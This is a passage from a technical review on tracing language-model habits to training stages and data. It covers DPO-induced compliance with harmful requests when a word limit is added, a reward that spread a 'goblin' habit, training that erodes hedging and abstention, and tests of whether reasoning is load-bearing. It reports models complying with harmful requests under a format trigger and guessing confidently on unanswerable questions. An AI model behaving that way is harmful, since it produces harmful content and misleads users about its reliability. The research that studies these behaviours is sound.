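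Hosting companies add further differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) compares hosted copies of open models with its own deployment of the official weights. For two of the first three models it covered, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring hosts produced about half as many output tokens as the reference, partly because some hosts cut responses off before the model has finished reasoning. Most hosts of the third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the reference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a case in which gpt-oss-120b performed equally well at low, medium and high reasoning effort on one host because the setting never reached the model.

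Developers who run their own models can have the same trouble with the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) deals with complaints that its coding tool had become forgetful and repetitive. Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and training the model to repeat itself less would not have fixed the bug.

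The check takes fairly little work. The developer runs the official weights with the recommended settings on hardware they control, removes any system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives the model), and confirms that the model gets roughly its published score on a known benchmark. They then measure the behaviour again and read a few dozen of the outputs, because the judge may be counting something else. If the behaviour disappears, they restore the original prompt and settings one at a time until it comes back.

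### Finding the training stage and the examples responsible

If the behaviour is real, the developer can look for when it appeared in training by giving the same prompts to copies of the model saved before and after each stage. Researchers did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does the same with OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer released copies from several stages of post-training. One copy had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the next had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

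After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests if the user added an instruction about format. The SFT and DPO copies both refused every time when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the words "no more than 50 words" were added, the SFT copy still refused every time, but the DPO copy complied in 95% of 100 attempts. The researchers found the same sharp rise in compliance across 120 prompts from real conversations, and a stronger one in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

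This suggests that the behaviour came from DPO, but the DPO data contained about 378,000 pairs of answers. To find the pairs responsible, the researchers built a probe. Their probe is a direction in the model's activations that represents the change in behaviour, rather than the small classifier that "probe" usually means.

They began with 8,000 generated harmful requests, and kept the 150 for which only the DPO copy gave a harmful answer, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each of the 150, they fed both copies' responses through the SFT copy, averaged the activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other. The probe, b, is the mean of these differences:

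b = mean of (activations for the DPO copy's response − activations for the SFT copy's response)

Each training pair has a similar vector, d, which represents what the pair teaches the model to prefer:

d = activations for the accepted answer − activations for the rejected answer

The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1:

score = (b · d) ÷ (|b| × |d|)

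A high score means the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the unwanted change. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers reverses the sign. In the five highest-scoring pairs, at 0.57 to 0.59, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest, at −0.57 to −0.63, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied, so training on this data pushed the model both towards complying with such requests and towards refusing them.

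The researchers changed the data and repeated the DPO training from the SFT copy, because similarity alone doesn't show that these pairs caused the behaviour. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63% compared with retraining on the full set. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels reduced harmful responses by 78%, with slightly worse performance on grade-school mathematics. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and dropping every pair that involved the four most implicated models reduced harmful responses by 84%. Since the baseline had the same training on the original data, this is strong evidence that the selected examples contributed to the behaviour. They don't account for all of it, because more than a third of the harmful responses remained after the 30,000 pairs were removed.

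Scoring the whole dataset with the finished probe cost about $30. A gradient-based method, which estimates each example's influence from the weight changes it would cause, cost about $320, and having GPT-5-mini rate every answer for toxicity cost about $500. The probe gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed only a small number.

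Filtering had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, but it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. This may mean that the model had also been learning when not to refuse from some of the removed pairs. A developer who filters training data to remove a habit should measure what else the model might have learned from those examples.

In practice, the method only works once someone has noticed the behaviour. Goodfire also compared random prompts with random training pairs and grouped the matches. This revealed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, changes in formatting and longer greetings, but Goodfire does not claim that this approach alone would have revealed the effect of formatting instructions.

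### Tracing a habit to a reward

Reinforcement learning may leave no accepted and rejected answers to compare, but a developer can check which reward favoured the habit. OpenAI did this after its models began using goblins in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for most of the mentions. OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

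This explained the habit in Nerdy responses but not elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of the creatures during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers reuse model outputs as training examples. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT‑5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Removing the reward would not have been enough while those examples remained, so the company also filtered the data.

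OpenAI's evidence for the cause is less direct than Goodfire's. It shows that the reward favoured the words and that the habit grew during training, but OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the reward to see how often it still mentioned goblins. This hardly matters for a harmless verbal habit, but if the habit might be load-bearing, retraining would be worth the expense because it would also show what else had changed.

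### Why origin does not settle function

A habit that began by accident may still have become useful. Jose considers "vestigial tokens", words left over from training that may no longer do anything, as one explanation for illegible reasoning. They could arise because a reward for the whole response also reinforces any meaningless phrase in it. Such a phrase does nothing at first, but every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers, and further training could lead the model to use those passes for part of the calculation. Deleting the phrase would then lower accuracy.

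A developer can use saved copies of the model to test whether it came to depend on a phrase during training. The developer blocks the phrase in an early copy and a late one, and compares each with a control that blocks an equally common but unrelated phrase. If the load is near zero in the early copy and clearly positive in the late one, the dependence developed between the two. Checking only where the phrase first appeared would not reveal this.

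A behaviour that was trained in for a purpose can also stop serving it. For example, hedges meant to warn readers become useless if the model ends up hedging every answer equally. A behaviour's origin still helps in deciding what to test. A habit learned from a reward for style is less likely to be part of how the model works out its answers than one learned from a reward for correct answers, and the examples that taught the habit suggest which other abilities might suffer if it is removed.

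Anthropic found that suppressing one habit hurt performance, without having to establish where the habit came from. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, which Anthropic says also made it better at hard problems. To save tokens, the company told the model in Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, the score was 3% lower with the word limits. A single drop among many tests could be chance, but this one appeared in both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

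## What was lost when training discouraged hedging and declining to answer

A hedge such as "probably" can show a reader which answers to check, and "I don't know" can replace an invented answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so a model that names a dose has made up the weight.

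Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how much hedges help people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer. Participants saw 50 hard questions about capital cities, each with an answer from an AI called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. When Marvin hedged every wrong answer and sounded certain about every right one, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. Without any cue, they would have made it about 50% of the time. The 97% figure is close to the most that hedges could help, because no real model's hedges match its errors so exactly.

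A few mistakes in when Marvin hedged made participants' choices much less accurate. In one version, Marvin stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 questions. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time on those 20 questions and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again. When Marvin hedged five right answers, participants scored 66% at first but recovered to 98%. Each version had 25 participants, so the figures are rough, but people seem to recover less fully from unwarranted confidence than from unwarranted doubt.

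Participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with something like "I'm certain", but relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. If a developer removes the hedge and leaves the answer, most readers will therefore treat the answer as confident.

### Reward models that mark hedges down

Zhou and colleagues also looked for when in training models began to prefer confident wording. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model built from people's preferences, expressed certainty more often than it hedged.

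The researchers then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, varying the wording of the answers. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Training a model to maximise these scores would discourage both expressions of certainty and hedges, hedges most strongly.

Under the standard method of training reward models, a score difference of d means a predicted chance of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d) that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The gap of 2.68 between certainty and hedging would therefore mean that people prefer certainty about 94% of the time. The people whose choices trained the reward model had a much milder preference, choosing text with hedges 8% less often than text with expressions of certainty and 9% less often than plain text. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight bias,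 but the comparison is inexact because the texts people compared also differed in many other ways.

The people may also have had a good reason to reject hedged text. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to indicate their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged answers. If hedged text is more often wrong, people could be rejecting it for its errors rather than its hedging.

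In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer responses that state higher confidence. They added a random confidence score to copies of the same response, from 0 to 3 in one copy and from 7 to 10 in the other. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response, so differences in answer quality could not explain the preference. A developer can run the same test on their own reward model before training, checking right and wrong answers separately. If the reward model prefers higher confidence in both, training with it is likely to make the model sound more confident whether or not it is right.

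It is less clear how much this bias harms calibration in practice. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For one Llama model, expected calibration error on common-sense questions fell from 0.208 to 0.173. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, so a model that stated high confidence in nearly every answer was now right more often. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, hardly moved, from 0.589 to 0.582. Chance is 0.5, so even before RLHF the model's stated confidence carried little information that training could remove.

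### Why guessing pays when abstention scores zero

A reward for correct answers penalises abstention but not hedging, because "probably Nouakchott" gets the same credit as "Nouakchott". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the penalty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of p and abstaining has 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

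Deducting k points for a wrong answer changes the expected score of a guess to:

expected score = p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence t, the examiner sets k = t ÷ (1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which seems to be a slip.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 points with no penalty, −0.4 with a penalty of 1 and −1.8 with a penalty of 3.

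By the same arithmetic, reinforcement learning could remove abstention without anyone intending it. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a hard question, as in DeepSeek-AI's method, and six are "I don't know", eight are wrong and two are lucky guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and every other response gets −0.38. The ten guesses, right and wrong, average +0.23, so training makes guessing more probable and abstaining less so. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the abstentions get +0.54 and the guesses average −0.32, so training favours abstaining instead. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to train with rewards that penalise wrong answers.

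If all ten guesses had been wrong, every response would have received the same reward and the question would not have changed the model. Training therefore removes abstention through questions the model sometimes guesses correctly. An unanswerable question has no right answer to reward, so if the model stops abstaining on these too, that is a side effect of training on other questions.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, which influence what developers train for. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. This gives developers an incentive to train models to abstain less, but we can't tell from this how much abstention a given training run will remove.

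### Unanswerable mathematics problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

To test whether models would decline to answer, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unanswerable. It could delete a necessary fact, make a condition vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. For example, it changed a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015 to say only "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of the alterations successful. For testing, they used 246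 problems that people had verified, plus two existing sets of unanswerable questions, one of word problems and one of factual questions.

After standard training, all four models abstained less on all three sets. Shi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, a reduction of 73%, and that the reduction exceeded 80% in some cases. In one example from the paper, a problem is missing a fact needed to solve it, and the trained model assumes that a list contains 18 numbers and confidently answers 37.

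They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table gives the results after standard training, followed by those after training on the mixture:

| Model | Declined: word problems | Declined: factual questions | Declined: altered competition problems | Accuracy: grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
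| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the models recovered far more abstention than they had lost. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up abstaining on 85% of the word problems, nearly three times its rate before any of this training. The smallest model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30% to reach an abstention rate of about 90%.

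Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which slightly understates it. Across the four models and five sets of solvable problems, accuracy fell in 14 of 20 comparisons and rose in one. The falls of 4 and 5 points on grade-school mathematics are too large to be sampling noise, since that test has 1,320 questions. Falls of up to 10 points on a 40-question competition are much less certain. Some of the loss may come from having fewer solvable problems to train on, and some from models declining problems they could solve. The loss grew with the share of unanswerable problems in the training data, and at 50%, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

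The rise on factual questions is hard to interpret because every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that declined them all would score 100%. Shi and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, since the models had trained only on mathematics. But the experiment rules out blanket refusal only in mathematics, where some problems were solvable.

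Later work found similar results with other rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) improved abstention in a 3-billion-parameter model while maintaining performance on answerable questions. It therefore seems possible to keep most of the benefit of reinforcement learning without losing abstention, if the reward accounts for it.

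### Which stages of training reduce abstention

AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing context, outdated information or no known answer. They tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. A small Llama model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

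The researchers compared two of the models with the ordinary models from which they had been fine-tuned for reasoning. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but it abstained just as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Both models learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so a reward for guessing can't be the direct cause. Those solutions nearly always ended in a definite answer, which may have been enough to make the models abstain less.

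Kirichenko and colleagues tested copies of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, saved after different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation mostly increased abstention. The final stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced it. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

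Training on preferences therefore doesn't always discourage expressions of doubt, although the results from Zhou and colleagues might suggest it does. The effect probably depends on which responses people preferred in the data and on whether the model declines to answer or hedges its answer.

### Whether the estimate of uncertainty survives

Restoring the hedges could be fairly easy if training has removed only the expression of uncertainty, but new wording won't help if training has also damaged the model's internal estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

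Some of the best evidence that a model can still estimate how likely it is to be right after such training comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). The paper reports that a model trained with RLHF gave probabilities that were too extreme on multiple-choice questions, and that a single temperature setting, 2.5, largely corrected them. The correction divides the model's raw scores for the options by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two options, a confidence of 97% becomes 80%, and 75% becomes 61%. The more confident answer stays more confident, so the correction adds no information about which answers are right, and any information that makes the corrected probabilities useful must already have been in the raw scores.

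If the AUROC is as high after training as before, the model can still separate right answers from wrong ones. This is a better check than calibration error alone, which can be zero even if every answer has the same confidence.

RLHF may not be the main cause of poor calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model through supervised fine-tuning on instructions and then RLHF. Fine-tuning made the model's token probabilities less well calibrated, and more training generally made them worse. A dataset of similar, machine-written examples worsened calibration more than a varied set written by volunteers. RLHF did not make calibration significantly worse after that.

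This result is weaker evidence in favour of RLHF than it looks. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which they had found limits the damage from fine-tuning on instructions. The model they started from was already badly calibrated, so RLHF had less calibration to damage. They also measured probabilities, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured words, and a model could stop hedging without any change in its probabilities. Other evidence does suggest that reinforcement learning harms calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but becomes less so after reinforcement learning.

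Newer measurements are also divided. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers makes them far too confident in their wrong ones. They argue that improving accuracy and reducing calibration error require conflicting changes to the model's weights. When they separated the two objectives, the model was as accurate as with the standard method and much better calibrated. It therefore did not need to be overconfident to answer well.

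Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, found almost no change in calibration, despite the title. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident language. Calibration error in the token probabilities rose from 0.097 to 0.103, well within the noise, and a control fine-tuned on correct answers scored 0.099. The reward may have changed what the model wrote without changing its probabilities, or the training may have been too weak to change much at all, since the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards reduced the error by 40% to 64% across the three models, so much of it could be corrected without retraining.

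The text of reasoning models is another sign that the estimate can persist even when the model doesn't express it in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, which often stated a definite conclusion anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain also increased abstention, without making the models much more likely to decline answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. However, not all doubts in the reasoning are informative, and counting them as abstentions produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

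On balance, the evidence suggests that training often suppresses a model's expression of uncertainty more than its underlying estimate. But most of these studies measured only the wording or only the probabilities, so they can't show how the two changed together in the same model. If a trial training run makes the wording less informative and lowers the AUROC of the probabilities, the developer may need to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

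Even if the estimate remains after training, losing the hedges may still do harm, because a model's wording may be a better guide than its probabilities to whether an answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their probabilities.

### Telling informative hedges from boilerplate

A caveat that a model attaches to every answer, such as "please verify this with a professional", doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. Removing it should not make the answers harder to judge.

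A developer can distinguish such boilerplate from informative hedges by checking whether the model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. It hedges 70 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones, so the hedge rates are 10% and 50%, a gap of 40 points with a standard error of about 3 points. Hedged answers are right 32% of the time and the rest are right 81% of the time, which is a large difference for a reader deciding whether to rely on an answer. If the model had instead hedged 90% of both groups, hedged and unhedged answers would each have been right 70% of the time, and a reader could not have used the hedges to judge which answers were more likely to be right.

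The hedges that Zhou and colleagues collected were only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Their averages imply that the models hedged roughly 17% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Training such hedges away would deprive readers of some information, but much less than the experiment with Marvin might suggest.

The test can show a gap in hedging between right and wrong answers even if the model hedges by topic alone. Suppose half the questions are medical. The model gets 50% of these right and hedges on 60% of them, while it gets 90% of the other questions right and hedges on 5% of them. Within each topic, it hedges equally often on right and wrong answers, but overall it hedges on 51% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. Readers would learn just as much from a notice that the model is less reliable on medical questions. The developer should therefore compare right and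 wrong answers within each topic, and if possible at similar levels of difficulty.

Each hedging phrase also needs its own count. If a model adds a standard disclaimer to every answer and "I'm not sure" to some of the wrong ones, its overall hedge rate is 100% for both right and wrong answers, and the test finds no difference. Separate counts would show that "I'm not sure" is informative and the disclaimer is boilerplate, so the developer could remove only the disclaimer. Zhou and colleagues identified 105 different hedging expressions in their models' outputs, so a search might have to cover many phrases.

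When a model says "I don't know", there is no answer to mark, so the developer can ask it the same questions again and tell it to give its best guess. They can then compare its accuracy on the questions it had declined with its accuracy on the rest. If it gets 15% of the declined questions right and 80% of the others, its abstentions were informative. If it gets 75% and 80%, it was declining many questions it could have answered, and training it to abstain less would probably help. This comparison works only for questions that have an answer.

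A caveat that fails the test may still be worth keeping for another reason. Advice to see a doctor can be useful even when the answer is correct, and a disclaimer may be legally required. The developer would have to measure those benefits separately, for example by checking whether users who get the advice are more likely to see a doctor.

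## Blocking long reasoning at run time to see whether accuracy falls

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and spend many of them rechecking results it already has. A developer who wants to train this habit away can first block it while the model runs, without changing the weights, and see whether accuracy falls on the same questions. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, put the cost of their test at $1 to $2 per model for each task. The test measures only accuracy, so the developer would need to measure separately what a monitor that reads the reasoning would lose.

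The developer can ban the words that introduce a recheck, ask the model to be brief, cut the reasoning short, delete a single step or insert a mistake into one. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they banned a second language.

### Banning the words that introduce a recheck

Before writing each token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. To ban a word, the developer sets its score to a large negative number, which forces the model to continue with something else.

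Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call their version NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They drew up a list of 17 words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also everyday words such as "but", "now" and "any". They found every token that contained one of these words, removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh", and banned the rest.

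The table gives accuracy on three school mathematics competitions before and after the ban, with the change in tokens in brackets. AMC is the easiest of the three.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
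| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on average, which makes a large loss unlikely for these models. A small loss is harder to rule out because each AIME has only 30 problems, so the standard error of a score is about 4 points even with five runs of each problem.

Results were worse for two models that reason about images, which lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks. The largest fall was from 34.8% to 27.5%, for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on EMMA-mini, where the ban cut its tokens by 60%. Wang, Feng and colleagues call NoWait "utility-preserving", which seems too strong given that the model lost a fifth of its correct answers there.

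Three smaller Qwen3 models also lost more accuracy as the problems got harder, falling by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models learned to reason by distillation (imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model), whereas Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute this to distillation, but the models' smaller size could also be the reason.

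Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tested a similar ban, ThinkTokenPenalty, on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. They banned eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but". They report that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 43.9% to 44.0%, with 30.6% fewer tokens. But the unweighted average of the individual scores in the same table falls from 41.5% to 40.9%. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points on four benchmarks and rose on the other two, so the ban may have slightly reduced accuracy overall.

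Failures from excessive reflection and truncated responses fell from 86% to 37%, apparently as a share of all failures. Since accuracy hardly changed, the model must have made more mistakes of other kinds. Ding and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and the average response on AIME 2024 without the ban was 7,410 tokens long, so many must have been cut off. With a higher limit, the unblocked model might have finished more of them and scored higher, which would have made the ban look worse.

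Ding and colleagues also trained the model to use these words less. It used 10% fewer tokens than a control trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and scored about a point higher. This comparison comes closer to measuring load than the ban does, because both models had been trained. It suggests that some of the reflection was unnecessary or slightly harmful, at least within 8,192 tokens.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached the opposite conclusion about the words themselves. They looked for points in the reasoning where the model's activations suddenly carried much more information about the correct answer. The tokens at these points were often "Wait", "Hmm", "So" and "Therefore". Suppressing such tokens significantly reduced accuracy, while suppressing the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect.

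The difference from NoWait may come from the choice of words, since "So" and "Therefore" usually carry an argument forward rather than interrupt it. Five of the six reasoning models in which Qian and colleagues measured these peaks were distilled, and distilled models did badly under NoWait too. Their control is a good idea, but it only works if the random tokens are about as common as the thinking tokens, because banning a token that the model rarely writes would have little effect whatever its function.

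### Asking for brevity and cutting the reasoning short

A developer can tell the model to be brief, but it may not comply. When Wang, Feng and colleagues gave an earlier version of QwQ a token budget in the prompt, its responses on AIME 2024 became only 3% shorter. If accuracy had stayed the same, that would have shown almost nothing about whether the model needs long reasoning.

A stronger method, NoThink, starts the model's reasoning with a sentence saying that it has finished thinking. On AIME 2024, this cut Qwen3-32B's tokens by 80% and its accuracy from 81.3% to 25.3%. The same model scored 83.3% under the word ban. Its reasoning as a whole was therefore strongly load-bearing on these problems, even though the banned words seemed unnecessary.

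Cutting the reasoning short gives more control over how much of it the model loses. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer each time. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

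To tell whether the reasoning is load-bearing, the developer has to count how many answers are right, not just how many change, because a changed answer isn't always a worse one. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, cutting the reasoning short changed the answers more than on any other task except algebra. But the full reasoning had raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about 1 point, compared with 15 for algebra.

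Where the reasoning is cut off also matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to add up 32 numbers. It got 1.2% of the sums right with no written steps and 57.6% when it wrote all of them. The researchers then took 288 sums it had solved, showed it the first four steps and made it answer immediately. It got none right. On a task like this, halving the reasoning could reduce accuracy nearly as much as removing it all.

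Reasoning can also become shorter without losing any steps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares short and wordy versions of the same reasoning, with the same facts, operations and intermediate values. An algorithm and a language-model judge both checked that the content matched. The wordy version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 1 to 4 points. The gain depended on the quality of the writing as well as its length.

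The count of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a combination qualified if the wordy version did better under either of the two checks. If wordiness made no difference and the checks were independent, we would expect about 24 by chance. The checks are surely not independent, so the number expected by chance is lower, but the effect could still be very small.

### Deleting single steps

Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time, showed the model the rest and asked for an answer. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". They also gave the model each sentence on its own, and call the share of sentences that are enough to recover the original answer "sufficiency". Across 16 models and six tasks, they found three patterns, which they define by necessity and by how much reasoning raises accuracy:

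| Pattern | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Necessity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Over 20 points | Over 20% | o4-mini: necessity of 74–88% on five of six tasks. DeepSeek-R1: 91–93% on mathematics |
| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics: accuracy rises from 2% to 96%, necessity is 1.4% |
| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | GPT-5.4 on judging the sentiment of reviews: necessity is 0.1% |

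The distinction is useful. With scaffolding, for example, removing all the reasoning should lower accuracy, even though no single sentence seems to matter. But some of the figures look wrong.

When Kimi-K2.5 had to classify reviews as positive or negative without reasoning first, it scored 3%, and 0% with stricter instructions about format. Guessing would score about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model can't answer without reasoning, but more likely its answers were missing or the software failed to read them. If the same thing happened on mathematics, where the model scored 2%, the 94-point gain from reasoning could be mostly measurement error.

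The results for o4-mini have a similar problem. When it saw a review along with one sentence of its own reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, again far below chance. Blank or unreadable replies would explain this, and they would also inflate necessity because they count as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected one such fault, in which their software misread Claude Opus's answers on a news classification task. The fix reduced necessity from 73% to 3.5%. A developer can check for this by giving the model back all of its reasoning and asking for the answer in the same way, which should almost never change the answer.

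Basu and Chakraborty also argue that reinforcement learning makes reasoning genuine. Their two DeepSeek-R1 models are weak evidence for this because both are distilled versions, trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

Even with accurate answers, the result depends on what the model can do after the deletion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues deleted the first three steps from human-written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. In one version of the test, the model saw only the remaining steps and had to read the answer from them, which it did correctly at least 97.6% of the time. In the other, it also saw the question and had to solve the problem again, and accuracy fell from 100% with the full solution to between 76.5% and 79.8%, depending on the style of the solution.

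The later steps of a solution usually contain the answer, so deleting an early step may change nothing even if the model needed it to write the later ones. This could explain much of the low necessity that Basu and Chakraborty found on mathematics. A fairer test is to delete the step and everything after it, then let the model continue. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this with sums of 32 numbers, Llama-3.1-8B went wrong 53.2% of the time if the cut came early in the sum and 12.4% if it came late.

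### Corrupting steps

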